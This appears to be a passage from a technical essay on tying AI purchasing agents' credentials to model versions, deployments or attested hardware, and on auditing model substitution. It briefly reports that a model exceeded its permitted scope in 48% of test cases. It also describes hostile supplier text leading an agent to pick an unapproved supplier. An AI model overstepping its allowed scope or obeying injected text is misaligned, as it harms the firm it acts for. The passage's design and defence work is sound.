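Kadaboina intends the supplier to choose based on its risk tolerance. A financial service might require `on_any_change`, while a low-stakes utility might accept `on_version_bump`.

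The formal specification is stricter. One of its properties is that no skill call (a request for one of the supplier's functions) occurs if the fingerprint has changed since the consent record was created. A supplier that chose `on_version_bump` would apparently give up this guarantee. The consent record in Kadaboina's demonstration uses that setting, so a new model alone would not have ended the consent.

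Kadaboina wrote the specification in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to another, and checked it with TLC, a program that explores every state the system can reach within set limits. The limits were three policy changes, two fingerprint changes and four adherence events for each period of consent. TLC found no violation of the nine properties it checked, which include a guarantee that a fingerprint change eventually leads to a new consent record. Kadaboina says this does not prove that the properties hold for larger numbers of changes. The check also covers only the protocol's logic, not the accuracy of the fingerprint, which the calling agent reports about itself.

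The supplier stores the consent records under a stable agent identifier, which belongs to the principal or organisation and not to a running process. A new model therefore inherits the old one's history, which would not happen if the agent's name included the model version. The new model may still need a new consent record before it can act. The records are append-only, so shutting down the old agent does not delete them.

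### What Agentic JWT's checksum covers

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) uses a similar hash, called an agent checksum, mainly to detect tampering and to stop one agent from impersonating another in the same program. The checksum covers the prompt, the configuration, and each tool's name, signature and description. The paper describes the configuration only as parameters specific to the agent or the language model, which could include the model's name, but the paper does not require it.

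*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a draft specification of the same system, is more precise about what the checksum covers. It must cover the agent's identifier, prompt and tools. The configuration, which may include the model's name, temperature and maximum output length, is optional. An operator could therefore follow the draft, leave out the configuration and move from Atlas 7.3 to Atlas 8.0 without changing the checksum. Even with the configuration included, the checksum does not cover the model's weights.

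The operator registers the agent with the authorization server, which computes the checksum from the submitted details. Whenever the agent needs a token, a library in the operator's software computes the checksum again, and the server compares the two. If they match, the server issues a token that should last about five minutes. Otherwise, it refuses and reports a possible "code integrity violation".

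To resume, the operator registers the new configuration under the same agent identifier. Its deployment software can do this automatically, without the firm's approval or a test of the agent. This is reasonable for detecting an intruder's changes, because an intruder who altered the prompt might not be able to register it. But the operator's own upgrade would take only moments to register, so *r* in the earlier calculation would be close to zero.

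The draft also makes gradual upgrades awkward. The server checks every request against the latest registration, so once the operator registers Atlas 8.0, instances still running Atlas 7.3 can get no more tokens. Going back could be harder still, because the server must reject any checksum already in its registry and may keep old registrations for audit. Read literally, these rules could prevent the operator from restoring the exact configuration it had on day 29. The operator could get around them by adding a harmless word to the prompt, which would change the checksum but leave the agent effectively the same.

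### A typo and a new model

Suppose the firm's agent starts with this configuration:

```
{
  "model": "atlas-7.3",
  "prompt": "Prefer the lowest price. Check delivary dates.",
  "temperature": 0.2,
  "tools": ["get_quote", "place_order"]
}
```

On day 12, somebody at the operator corrects "delivary" to "delivery". On day 30, the operator changes the model. The fingerprints might look like this (the values are invented):

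```
day 1    6c1f...   original configuration
day 12   b07a...   one letter corrected
day 30   e93d...   Atlas 8.0 instead of Atlas 7.3
```

On average, about half of the 256 bits in a SHA-256 hash change whether the input changes by one letter or completely. The supplier can see that something changed on day 12 and again on day 30, but it cannot tell which change was the typo. If its setting is `on_capability_change`, it blocks the agent both times.

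ACAP and Agentic JWT would treat some other changes differently:

| Change | ACAP fingerprint | Agentic JWT checksum |
|---|---|---|
| Typo corrected in the prompt | Changes | Changes |
| Blank line added to the prompt | Changes | Stays the same |
| Atlas 7.3 replaced with Atlas 8.0 | Changes | Changes only if the model's name is included |
| Tool's code rewritten, description unchanged | Probably stays the same | Stays the same by default |
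| Model altered by the provider under the same name | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The blank line does not affect the hash in Agentic JWT because Goswami's software tidies line breaks and surrounding spaces first. If the operator asks for a "deep" checksum, the software also hashes a tool's code, ignoring comments and formatting but detecting changes to the logic. Tidying of this kind cannot safely remove a spelling mistake, because a changed letter might change the meaning.

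### Objections to exact binding

The most obvious objection is that trivial edits, such as fixing the typo, revoke authority. If the agent deals with 40 suppliers and each has a ten-clause policy, which Kadaboina considers a typical size, correcting one letter could require the agent to evaluate 400 clauses. A machine can do that fairly easily, but a purchasing manager asked to approve 40 suppliers again would probably soon stop reading the requests. Kadaboina accepts that a minor prompt edit may not affect how an agent reads a policy, and suggests that a later version could distinguish material changes from immaterial ones.

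The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "$500" to "$5000" in the agent's instructions adds one character but could affect the firm far more than a new model would. A rule that responds to every edit at least does not require anyone to recognise the important ones in advance. It makes most sense for an agent whose configuration rarely changes and whose mistakes are expensive.

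Behaviour can also change while every name in the fingerprint stays the same. The provider may update the model behind an alias, or change protections that the operator never sees. AISI, for example, got its results from models without the developer's cyber classifiers. OpenAI could turn such a classifier on or off without changing the model's name, and neither ACAP nor Agentic JWT includes it in the hash. An agent can vary even when nothing has changed, as in Kadaboina's example of an agent interpreting the same policy differently in two runs.

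This objection is correct that an unchanged fingerprint proves only that the listed fields are the same. It is a weaker reason to ignore a changed fingerprint, because learning of a move from Atlas 7.3 to Atlas 8.0 is useful to a supplier even if it will miss other changes. The operator can reduce the number of missed changes by using dated model names instead of aliases, and the firm can set an expiry date so that its approval does not depend entirely on detecting changes.

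Some operators may object that version claims reveal their upgrade schedule. A competitor that also sells to the firm's suppliers might learn when the operator adopted a model, and an attacker could look up that model's known weaknesses. A hash of the full configuration hides more than a version number, because an outsider would have to guess the prompt as well as the model. But suppliers can still see when the hash changes, because ACAP sends the fingerprint to every supplier and Agentic JWT requires the checksum in every token. If the authorization server checked the hash and left it out of the token, suppliers would see only that the agent's token was valid.

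The operator may also be unable to keep the approved version. If Atlas's developer withdraws version 7.3 on day 60, a 90-day approval for that version is unusable for the last 30 days. An operator can avoid this if it holds a copy of the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. The problem rarely arises for a task that takes an afternoon, but for a longer approval, the firm and the operator need to test a successor while the old model is still available.

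More seriously, exact binding may give operators a reason to delay safety fixes. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted scope in 48% of the test cases, while its replacement did so in none. OpenAI also considers Sol significantly less robust than its replacement to prompt injection, where hostile text in a web page or message gives the agent new instructions. An operator that stayed with Sol to keep its credentials valid would have kept both weaknesses. The more work a renewal takes, the longer an operator is likely to put off the upgrade. Automatic renewal removes most of the delay, but it also removes the review that was the reason for making credentials lapse.

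Renewing the delegation before the switch would avoid much of this. The operator could test Atlas 8.0 on past purchasing decisions, without permission to place orders, and show the firm the results. If the manager is satisfied, she can sign a delegation that names both Atlas 7.3 and Atlas 8.0. The operator could then upgrade on day 30 without interruption and return to 7.3 if 8.0 caused trouble. ACAP has no obvious way to support this, because each consent record contains a single fingerprint, and Agentic JWT accepts only the latest registration. Early renewal also does not help with an urgent fix that arrives overnight. The firm would then have to leave the faulty version in service, stop the agent, or let it continue on a version that nobody at the firm has approved.

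## Tying authority to the deployment or the principal

With relationship binding, the firm's grant names the operator's `buying-agent` service, so the operator can install an overnight fix and the agent can keep placing orders with the same credential. The argument for this depends on who is responsible for the agent, not on evidence about a particular model.

A model has no authority of its own. The supplier could rely on the day 29 order because the firm had agreed to let the agent buy for it, regardless of how well Atlas 7.3 negotiated. Responsibility also lies with people and companies rather than the model. If the agent orders 4,000 boxes instead of 400, the supplier will invoice the firm, which may be able to recover the loss from the operator. The supplier also needs a lasting name for the agent so that it can add up the agent's orders against a monthly limit, find old orders in a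 dispute, and block the agent. These matters all concern the firm and the operator, so on this argument the credential should follow their relationship, whichever model is in use.

The authority comes from the firm, but that does not settle what the firm gave it to. A company that hires a courier service seldom cares which driver turns up, while one that hires a particular barrister would probably object to a substitute. A manager who approves `buying-agent` could intend either kind of arrangement, and the credential does not record which.

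Responsibility can replace checks on the model only if the party that chooses the model bears enough of the cost of a bad choice. Suppose a cheaper model saves the operator $200 a month but makes bad orders one percentage point more often. At two orders a day and $1,000 per bad order, the expected extra loss is:

60 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $600 a month

An operator that has to repay the full $600 loss will keep the better model, because switching saves it only $200. If its contract makes it repay only a quarter of the loss, it will switch, since it pays $150 to save $200, and the firm loses the other $450. In this example the operator has a reason to keep the better model only if it bears more than a third of the loss. A contract that caps its liability at a month's fees could easily fall short of that.

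The supplier needs a lasting name for the agent, but an agent can keep its name and still lose its authority. McGuinness separates the two when an agent changes its key. The agent keeps its identifier, so the supplier's records still apply, but it can no longer use its old refresh token and must get new tokens through a fresh grant or a token exchange. An authorization server could treat a change of model the same way. The need for good records is therefore a reason to keep the name `buying-agent` on day 30. Whether the firm's approval should also continue depends on what the firm meant to approve and who pays for mistakes.

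### The firm's own agent and a vendor's agent

If the firm runs the agent itself, it is both principal and operator. Its own staff choose Atlas 8.0, and they can read the prompt and test the new model on past purchasing decisions before switching. Requiring the firm to approve its own upgrade would mostly add a step, although a large company might want its purchasing department to approve a change made by its IT department. Relationship binding works well here because the party that gave the authority also controls the software that uses it.

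If the agent comes from a vendor, however, the firm may be unable to inspect the prompt, the tools or the model, and the vendor can change all of them. If the firm ties its approval to the deployment, it accepts whatever the vendor later runs under that name, so it is trusting the vendor's future decisions as well as its current product. This can still be sensible if the vendor has a good record and a contract that makes it pay for bad orders.

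An ordinary token looks the same in both cases, so the supplier cannot tell them apart. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes one remedy, a proposal by Ni and Liu for a credential that ties an agent's identity to its owner's. The supplier would then know whom to contact about a bad order, but not necessarily who picks the model, since a firm could own an agent that a vendor maintains.

### Agents as workloads

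*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the main IETF proposal on agent identity, is close to relationship binding. It shows how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Kasselman, Lombardo and their colleagues work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the proposal, and the IETF now lists the July 2026 version described here as replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

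A workload is running software with its own identity, such as a payroll program that signs in to a database. In the July version, an agent is a workload that works in a loop. It sends the available context to a language model and uses the output to help choose a tool. It then calls the tool, may send the result back to the model, and repeats these steps until the task is finished.

In this account, the agent is the program that runs the loop. The model is a service the program calls, as it might call a database of freight prices, and the program may even have to sign in to the model with its own credential. Moving from Atlas 7.3 to Atlas 8.0 therefore changes a service the agent uses but not the agent's identity. This is convenient for organising credentials but less convincing as a description of what the firm approved, because the model makes most of the decisions about which boxes to buy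 and at what price.

Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one workload identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of the workload identity. For the firm's agent it might be:

```
wimse://operator.example/agents/buying-agent
```

The agent also needs a credential that links this identifier to a cryptographic key. It must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. Before issuing or renewing the credential, the operator's provisioning system checks the agent's software, settings and environment, which is called a posture assessment.

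Suppose each credential lasts an hour:

1. At 10:00, the provisioning system checks the agent and issues a credential.
2. At 10:20, the operator switches from Atlas 7.3 to Atlas 8.0. The credential stays valid.
3. At 11:00, the agent needs a new credential, and the system checks it again.

Whether the system detects the switch at 11:00 depends on what it checks. Kasselman and colleagues list signals such as software integrity measurements, hardware evidence, configuration state and operator statements, but not the model version. An operator who counts the model's name as part of the configuration could detect the switch, but one who checks only the program that runs the loop would not, because that program has not changed.

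If the system detects the upgrade, it can refuse the credential, shorten its lifetime, add an attribute that names the new model, or issue the credential under a different identifier. Refusing the credential until somebody approves Atlas 8.0 would amount to exact binding. Kasselman and colleagues don't require any particular kind of assessment, so two operators could both follow the proposal and treat the same upgrade in opposite ways.

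| Part of the proposal | Effect of moving to Atlas 8.0 |
|---|---|
| Workload identifier | None, unless the issuer includes the model version in it |
| Short-lived credential | None before the next renewal |
| Posture assessment | Depends on whether the operator's policy covers the model |
| OAuth access token, with the agent as `client_id` and the firm as `sub` | None by default |
| Ban on giving the model access to credentials | Applies to the new model too |

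The ban in the last row removes one risk of an upgrade. The agent's software holds the keys, so hostile text on a web page cannot make the new model reveal them. But the model can still send the software a bad order, and the software may place it. Bu's mailing-list reply *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (2026) suggests putting the credentials behind a separate component that checks each request against a policy and can reject it. Such a component could enforce a list of approved suppliers even if hostile text had led the new model to choose another.

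An upgrade could also change what access the agent requests. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission, usually a natural-language objective such as "keep the warehouse stocked with packaging". The agent has to work out which services and permissions the mission requires before it requests access, and the proposal doesn't specify how. Atlas 8.0 might decide that it needs the firm's sales forecasts, which Atlas 7.3 never requested. As with a new tool, the manager would find out only because the agent needed a new permission.

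The proposal lets any participant subscribe to security notices between renewals through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending them between systems. Examples include a revoked session, a suspected token replay and a change in risk level, and the recipient should restrict access in response. A model upgrade is not among the examples, but the operator and the supplier could agree to treat one as a change in risk level. The supplier might then lower the cap from $5,000 to $500 for the new model's first week. This would protect the supplier and the firm without a new approval, if the operator sent the notice.

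### What the issuer counts as one agent

A single stable identifier sounds like a firm commitment to relationship binding, but the issuer decides what the identifier covers. According to Rosomakho and Salowey (2026), in *Workload Identifier*, the IETF draft that defines these identifiers, one identifier can stand for a whole service with many running copies or for a single copy. One of their examples even contains a SHA-256 hash to identify specific code. The operator could follow that pattern and issue:

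```
wimse://operator.example/buying-agent/atlas-7.3
```

This identifier would also be stable, because it would only ever refer to the buying agent on Atlas 7.3. On day 30 the operator would retire it and issue another. Exact binding and relationship binding can therefore both use stable identifiers, and choosing between them requires first deciding whether the agent on Atlas 8.0 is the same workload.

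Rosomakho and Salowey define a workload as "software executing for a specific purpose", which suggests that an agent usually remains the same workload when its model changes. The agent bought packaging for the firm on day 29 and still does so on day 31. But they wrote the definition for software in general, and it doesn't cover how well the software must serve its purpose.

Bu quotes in full Yaron Sheffer's June 2026 review of the agent proposal. Sheffer thinks workload identity suits organisations that build, manage and attest their own software, but is much less suitable for agents rented from outside vendors, because the customer may be unable to attest the agent, put credentials into it or control how long its identity lasts. In the firm's case, the vendor would assess the posture of its own agent under its own policy. This would give the firm some protection against an intruder who tampered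 with the vendor's software, but none against the vendor choosing to use a cheaper model.

Sheffer also asked for a procedure for retiring agents that keeps their identifiers available for later investigations. The July version still describes only how to issue and renew credentials. If the operator retires `buying-agent` on day 60 and the firm disputes an order the following year, the supplier will need to know who was responsible for the agent with that name when it placed the order.

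### Authority for agents that do not exist yet

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) extends relationship binding and adapts the work of Kasselman and colleagues to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Carleton works at Anthropic but says the proposal is exploratory and does not indicate the company's position.

The problem is a practical one. The employee who creates an agent usually has no power to set up its access to other services. As a result, companies tend to let all their agents on a platform share one credential. Carleton proposes the following procedure instead:

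1. An administrator at the customer makes one entry at the service's authorization server. It names the platform's issuer for that customer and sets out which agent properties lead to which permissions.
2. An employee creates an agent on the platform. Neither the service nor the administrator has to do anything.
3. The platform signs a short statement with the agent's identifier and its properties, such as its group and role. In Carleton's example, the statement expires after five minutes.
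4. The authorization server accepts the statement, even if it has never seen that identifier before, and issues an access token.

In this arrangement, the administrator approves a class of agents, such as all those with the role "responder", rather than a particular one. The initial properties are a display name, a namespace, groups, roles and an optional context such as a chat channel. The model is not among them, although a platform could add it as an extra property. Changing the model matters fairly little under this scheme, since even an entirely new agent can get access without a separate approval.

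Carleton limits the proposal to agents that act on their own behalf, such as a support agent that sorts incoming tickets. The small firm's buying agent acts for the firm, so it would need an additional delegation mechanism. A badly sorted ticket mainly wastes the company's time, but an order commits the firm to pay somebody else, so an administrator could reasonably approve agents by role for work like sorting tickets and still want a separate grant for work like buying.

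### Identifiers derived from keys and from models

Some of McGuinness's reasons for not deriving an agent's identifier from its key are also reasons not to include the model version in the identifier. One is that an auditor can't learn anything about the agent from a hash of its key. The same is true of a configuration fingerprint. This objection doesn't apply to a readable identifier such as `buying-agent/atlas-7.3`, which an auditor might well find useful.

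The more important reason is continuity. If the key determines the identifier, the supplier sees every new key as a new actor. The supplier's logs and rules then stop matching the agent whenever the operator moves the software to another machine or replaces the key for security. An identifier based on the model would stop matching them at each upgrade, and perhaps during a task if the operator's software fell back on another model.

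A new identity after a key change is a false alarm, because the agent behaves as before. A new model, however, may behave differently, and the supplier may want to know. But a new identifier is a poor way to tell the supplier, which would lose the history it needs for comparison. If `buying-agent` suddenly doubles its orders after an upgrade, the supplier can see this only if it knows that the old and new orders came from the same agent.

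McGuinness also points out that the token already identifies the key in its `cnf` claim, so an identifier based on the key would add no information. This argument is weaker for an identifier based on the model version, because the Profile's claim for the model is optional. If the token omits that claim, the version in the identifier could be the supplier's only indication of the model. Requiring the claim would solve this.

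Suppliers could try to preserve continuity by treating every identifier that begins with `buying-agent/` as the same agent. Rosomakho and Salowey advise against such matching unless a policy explicitly provides for it, because it can let in software that nobody meant to authorise. Carleton forbids services from looking for any patterns in the identifier. A supplier that followed this advice would have to list each version separately, and would not recognise an upgraded agent until it had listed the new version.

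These reasons are much weaker for a short-lived agent. Prakash proposes names based on web domains for long-lived agents, which let an agent replace its keys and keep its name. For a sub-agent started for a single task, the public key itself is the identifier. This is reasonable if the sub-agent finishes before anyone needs to replace its key. By the same reasoning, including a model version in the identifier would do little harm for a sub-agent that summarises one document on Scout 2.0 and then stops, but it would be a nuisance for a buying agent with a 90-day grant.

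### A weaker model under the same name

Relationship binding makes it easy for a vendor to replace Atlas 7.3 with a cheaper and worse model without telling the firm. Every check in the supplier's system would still succeed. The firm might notice only after several weeks of higher prices, and would have no obvious reason to blame the model.

Defenders of relationship binding can reply that a dishonest vendor could also defeat exact binding by continuing to report Atlas 7.3 after changing the model. This is true where the vendor itself reports the model version. But the vendor would then have to make a false statement, which the firm could use against it later, while under relationship binding it can simply say nothing. The firm can narrow that difference by requiring notice of model changes in the contract, which an honest vendor should have little trouble accepting.

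It can also limit the damage. In Prakash's scheme, the party that starts the delegation signs a statement with the permitted actions, a budget ceiling, an expiry time and a limit on further delegation. These terms don't specify a model, so if the firm set the budget at $30,000, the agent could place six orders of $5,000 but not twenty, whichever model it used. Somebody would have to keep a running total across all suppliers, since each of 40 suppliers could otherwise accept $30,000 of orders, for a total of $1.2 million. A budget also doesn't control quality, so a weak model could spend the whole $30,000 on poor boxes.

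### What the manager agreed to

The manager may object that she approved an agent she had watched running on Atlas 7.3, and that the operator has now given her a different one. The best reply is that she approved a service, and people who buy software services expect the supplier to improve them. The strength of this reply depends on what the operator told her. If the operator wrote "the operator may change the model" on the approval page, her objection is weak. It is much stronger if the operator advertised "purchasing by Atlas 7.3" there, even if the token named only `buying-agent`.

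Operators could avoid some of these disputes by telling the manager about the upgrade and letting her withdraw. A pop-up message in the agent's own interface would be enough to notify her, but not to obtain a new approval under the rules of Kasselman and colleagues. They require the agent to turn a user's confirmation into a grant from the authorization server before it uses protected resources. Without that grant, the supplier would have to trust the operator's claim that the manager had clicked "yes".

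A right to withdraw is useful only if it takes effect quickly. If the authorization server stops renewing tokens that last 30 minutes, an agent that places two orders a day will probably not place another, but one that places an order a minute could place 30 more, worth up to $150,000 at the cap. Because the agent's name is stable, the supplier can block `buying-agent` at once instead of waiting for its tokens to expire. In Carleton's design, the platform retires an agent by ceasing to sign statements about it, so a customer who distrusts the platform would have to ask the service to block the agent's identifier.

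### Selling or repurposing a deployment

An operator could also sell the agent service to a company the firm would never have chosen. Workload identifiers give some protection against this because they include a domain name that should belong to the organisation responsible for them. If the buyer moved the agent to its own domain, the identifier would change from `wimse://operator.example/agents/buying-agent` to `wimse://buyer.example/agents/buying-agent`. Systems that use these identifiers must compare them in full, so the supplier's system would reject the new one until somebody approved it.

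The protection fails if the buyer takes over the domain too. A grant tied to the operator's legal name could still detect that sale. Neither measure would help if the buyer bought the whole company, because the domain, the legal entity and the keys could all stay the same. Exact binding would not detect the sale either if the new owners kept Atlas 7.3 and the old prompt. The firm would need a contract that requires notice of a change of ownership.

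Repurposing is harder to spot. Suppose the vendor starts taking commissions from certain suppliers and tells the agent to favour them. The model, owner and name stay the same, but the agent no longer looks only for the best price for the firm. Rosomakho and Salowey say that issuers should not reuse an identifier for a different workload unless they mean to, because the new workload could inherit unintended permissions. Since they define a workload by its purpose, the commission-driven agent arguably needs a new identifier even though it still runs on Atlas 7.3.

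The vendor would probably disagree and describe the change as a new feature. It also usually controls the identifier, and McGuinness notes that an authorization server cannot tell from a signed statement whether the issuer assigns identifiers properly. The Profile advises using only issuers whose practices the client has audited. A small firm is unlikely to audit its vendor, but it can write the purpose into the contract, forbid commissions from suppliers, and keep the grant short enough that the firm has to revisit the arrangement.

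## Proving which model is behind a credential

A condition such as "Atlas 7.3 only" is only as reliable as the proof that Atlas 7.3 is running. If the vendor runs a different model but reports Atlas 7.3, the supplier's check will still pass, and the self-reported fingerprints in Kadaboina's and Goswami's protocols would not reveal the substitution.

Proof of which model is behind a credential can come from the hardware that runs the model, from tests of its answers, or from cryptography. Each method needs cooperation from different parties and leaves someone able to cheat.

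### From a running model to the supplier's decision

The IETF's remote attestation architecture defines three roles. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself, such as a signed hash of the software it has loaded. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and a list of expected values. The relying party receives the verifier's result and decides whether to act on it. The supplier, as the relying party, therefore does not need to know how to recognise a genuine chip's signature or which hash belongs to Atlas 7.3.

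Suppose the operator runs Atlas 7.3 on its own server, with hardware that can sign statements about what the server has loaded. An order could then go through as follows:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The server hashes its software and the model's weights. The hardware signs the hashes together with the nonce, and the server sends the result as evidence.
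3. The verifier checks the signature with the chip maker's public keys and looks for the hashes in its list of approved software and models.
4. The verifier reports the result to the authorization server, which issues a token that lists Atlas 7.3.
5. The supplier's service checks the token and accepts the order.

If the operator has loaded the cheaper model, the hash from step 2 is not on the list in step 3, so the authorization server can refuse the token.

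*EnclaveX* (2026) timed the exchange at about 1.18 seconds on a protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The attester and verifier ran on the same machine, so a real exchange would add network delays, but even a few seconds per 30-minute token would hardly slow a buying agent.

In the Agent Instance Profile, the authorization server uses the hardware evidence for its own policy and by default does not pass it on. The supplier therefore has to trust the authorization server's check, unless it runs that server itself. McGuinness also uses "attester" for the authority that signs the statement about the agent, whereas in the IETF architecture the attester is the machine being examined. So calling a model "attested" could mean that a chip has measured the weights, or only that the platform has looked up a setting.

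### The Profile's three levels of assurance

McGuinness sorts attesters by their relation to the agent platform:

| Level | Who signs the statement | What it proves | Who can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform self-attestation | The platform's own control system | That the platform made the statement | The platform, or anyone with its signing key |
| Hardware-rooted attestation | An attester that includes evidence from protected hardware | That a genuine chip measured certain software | Anyone who defeats the hardware; the platform, for anything the chip did not measure |
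| Independent attestation | A party other than the platform's operator | That an outsider vouches for the agent | The outsider, or the platform if it supplies the outsider's facts |

Self-attestation still has some value because a hijacked agent cannot rewrite the record of its own model if the platform keeps its control system separate from the software that runs the agents. But it offers no protection against the platform itself, and McGuinness forbids relying services to treat a self-attested model claim as independently verified.

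An independent attester has less reason to lie, but it may know no more than the firm does. McGuinness gives the example of an enterprise that attests the agents it runs on somebody else's platform. The small firm could do this for its buying agent, but it would probably take the model's name from the vendor's settings page and sign that. An independent attester's signature is much more trustworthy if the attester can inspect the vendor's servers or receives hardware evidence from them.

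The supplier may not be able to tell from a token which level it is getting. McGuinness decided against a standard claim for the level because the authorization server judges it when choosing whom to trust, and a claim would make that judgment look like an attested fact. A supplier that wants hardware evidence for large orders has to arrange it with the authorization server.

The Profile allows a platform to send its statement in two ways, which differ in who chooses the attester. With a client instance assertion, the platform's registration lists the attesters that may vouch for its agents. With a client attestation, which comes from a separate IETF draft, the authorization server decides which attesters to accept, and the platform cannot narrow the choice within the protocol. An attester that the server trusts by mistake could create agents under the platform's name. In this second method,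 the attester's key also supports the platform's sign-in, the agent's identity and the model claim, so anyone who stole the key could forge all three.

Kasselman and colleagues let the operator choose the evidence, although they suggest that riskier deployments may require several independent signals. A supplier that knows only that an agent follows their proposal therefore knows nothing about the agent's model.

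All of this is weaker for an agent on the purchasing manager's laptop. According to McGuinness, the attester in that case vouches only that it issued the session to a signed-in account and linked that session to a key. Anyone with her platform password could start an agent in her name and get a genuine statement about it. *AttestLLM* (2025) offers a check for models that run on the user's device. The developer embeds a watermark in the model's layers, and protected hardware on the device tests randomly chosen layers for it at intervals. If a test gets no answer in time, the hardware stops the application.

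### Measuring a model inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the administrator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for large models. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and the connection to it. An outsider can check the arrangement through two signed reports, one on the virtual machine and one on the GPU.

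These reports identify the virtual machine and the state of the GPU. The model's weights are usually data that the machine loads later, so software inside the TEE has to hash them and add the result. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that does this on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. For one request to a model, it works roughly like this:

1. The requester sends a prompt and a challenge.
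2. The protected virtual machine loads the model and the prompt into its own memory and hashes them.
3. The model produces its answer. The software hashes that too, and obtains a signed report from the GPU.
4. The CPU puts these measurements into a report, and an Intel component checks the report and converts it into a signed quote.
5. The requester passes the answer and the quote to whoever wants to check them, who consults Intel and NVIDIA.

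A party can check the quote without having taken part in the exchange. This suits delegation because the supplier could check an order after the agent had drafted it.

The Profile has a place for such evidence. Its `agent_runtime` claim can contain an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed token for facts about a device or its software, which the IETF standardised as RFC 9711. Decoded, the token for the firm's agent might include these fields:

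```
"eat_nonce":    "k3Vx9QmT",   the verifier's random number
"code_hash":    "91be...",    the agent's software
"weights_hash": "d20c..."     Atlas 7.3
```

The last two field names are invented. The Profile does not specify how to record a model's weights in an EAT, so the attester and the authorization server would have to agree on that.

The performance overhead is modest. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4–8% throughput loss on H100 GPUs in confidential mode, and the loss shrank with larger batches and inputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations. They aimed to keep overhead low relative to confidential computing without attestation, so the two figures probably compound, to about 20% at most.

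Somebody also has to establish that hash `d20c...` belongs to Atlas 7.3. Anyone can download open weights and compute their hash, but only the developer can publish the hash of a closed model. A compressed copy has a different hash, so the list needs an entry for each version that operators run. If a testing organisation publishes the hash of the model it examined, the firm can check that the agent uses the same model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the safety test itself inside a TEE so that the operator of a self-driving car, for example, could later show a court that the car's model was the one the auditors tested.

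For agents, the main weakness of hardware attestation is the remote model call. If the model is a separate service, the operator could run the agent's own program in a TEE and produce valid evidence about it while the model runs in another company's data centre. The evidence might cover the setting `"model": "atlas-7.3"`, but this would prove only which model the program requested. To show which model produced the answer, the model's provider would also have to run the model in a TEE, and the agent's program would have to check the provider's evidence before using the answer.

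An operator could also run Atlas 7.3 in a TEE but have another model write the orders. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) addresses this with a signed statement that links the weights, system prompt and inputs to a particular output. The supplier could then require the order to match the signed output. Another option is to keep the agent's private key inside the TEE, so that only the measured software could submit an order.

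That system hashes the weights once, at startup, which is reasonable if the measured software cannot load other weights afterwards. Prompts are harder to cover because many agents fetch their instructions from a database when a task begins, and read web pages and supplier messages while they work. A startup hash includes none of this text. Evidence about each request can include it, but the verifier must then decide whether a prompt it has never seen is acceptable, and a hash does not help with that decision.

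A correct hash also does not show that the agent will buy well. Otsuka and colleagues make this point about workload credentials, which authenticate "the container and not the content", and it applies to weights too. Hostile text in a supplier's message can mislead Atlas 7.3 even when every measurement is correct.

The hardware can also fail. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust Intel's and NVIDIA's chips and exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connection or swapping the GPU. A vendor that owns its servers has the physical access these attacks require, while one that rents from a cloud company would need that company's help. Neither vendor is likely to attempt such an attack over a $4,800 order. Song (2026) objects more broadly in *FlashProve-Next* that a TEE only moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware.

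### What tests of the answers can show

If the vendor offers no evidence, the firm can still send prompts to the model and study the answers. Such audits have found many discrepancies. In a 2025 audit cited by *AgentProv* (2026), Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints because their answers followed a different distribution from the reference model's. Some of the 11 may not be fraudulent, since compression or unusual settings can also change the answers.

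Telling honest variation from substitution is the main difficulty. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackles it with the help of a local copy of the claimed model. For each token in an answer, the auditor computes the surprisal *s*, which is high when the claimed model would have been unlikely to choose that token. The auditor also computes the average surprisal *H* and the variance *σ*² that the model's own choices would have at that point. The score for the whole answer is:

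*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

An ordinary answer from the claimed model should score near zero. An honest provider's temperature setting or system prompt shifts all the scores together, so the auditor uses the temperature at which the scores add up to about zero. The endpoint fails if the number of answers that still score above 3 exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

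One audit takes 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in API charges and needs two to eight minutes on a GPU. Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The detection rates below are for endpoints that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B, with the provider's default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Actual source of some answers | Detected when it wrote 10% | Detected when it wrote 25% |
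|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third-party provider | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |

The test is therefore weakest for the case that matters most to exact binding, an older release in place of a newer one. Detection of 10% substitution stayed at zero for the developer's platform even after the audit doubled to 400 requests. An update replaces every answer rather than a quarter of them, but this may not make it easier to detect, because the method removes any shift that all the answers share and could remove some of the difference between two releases.

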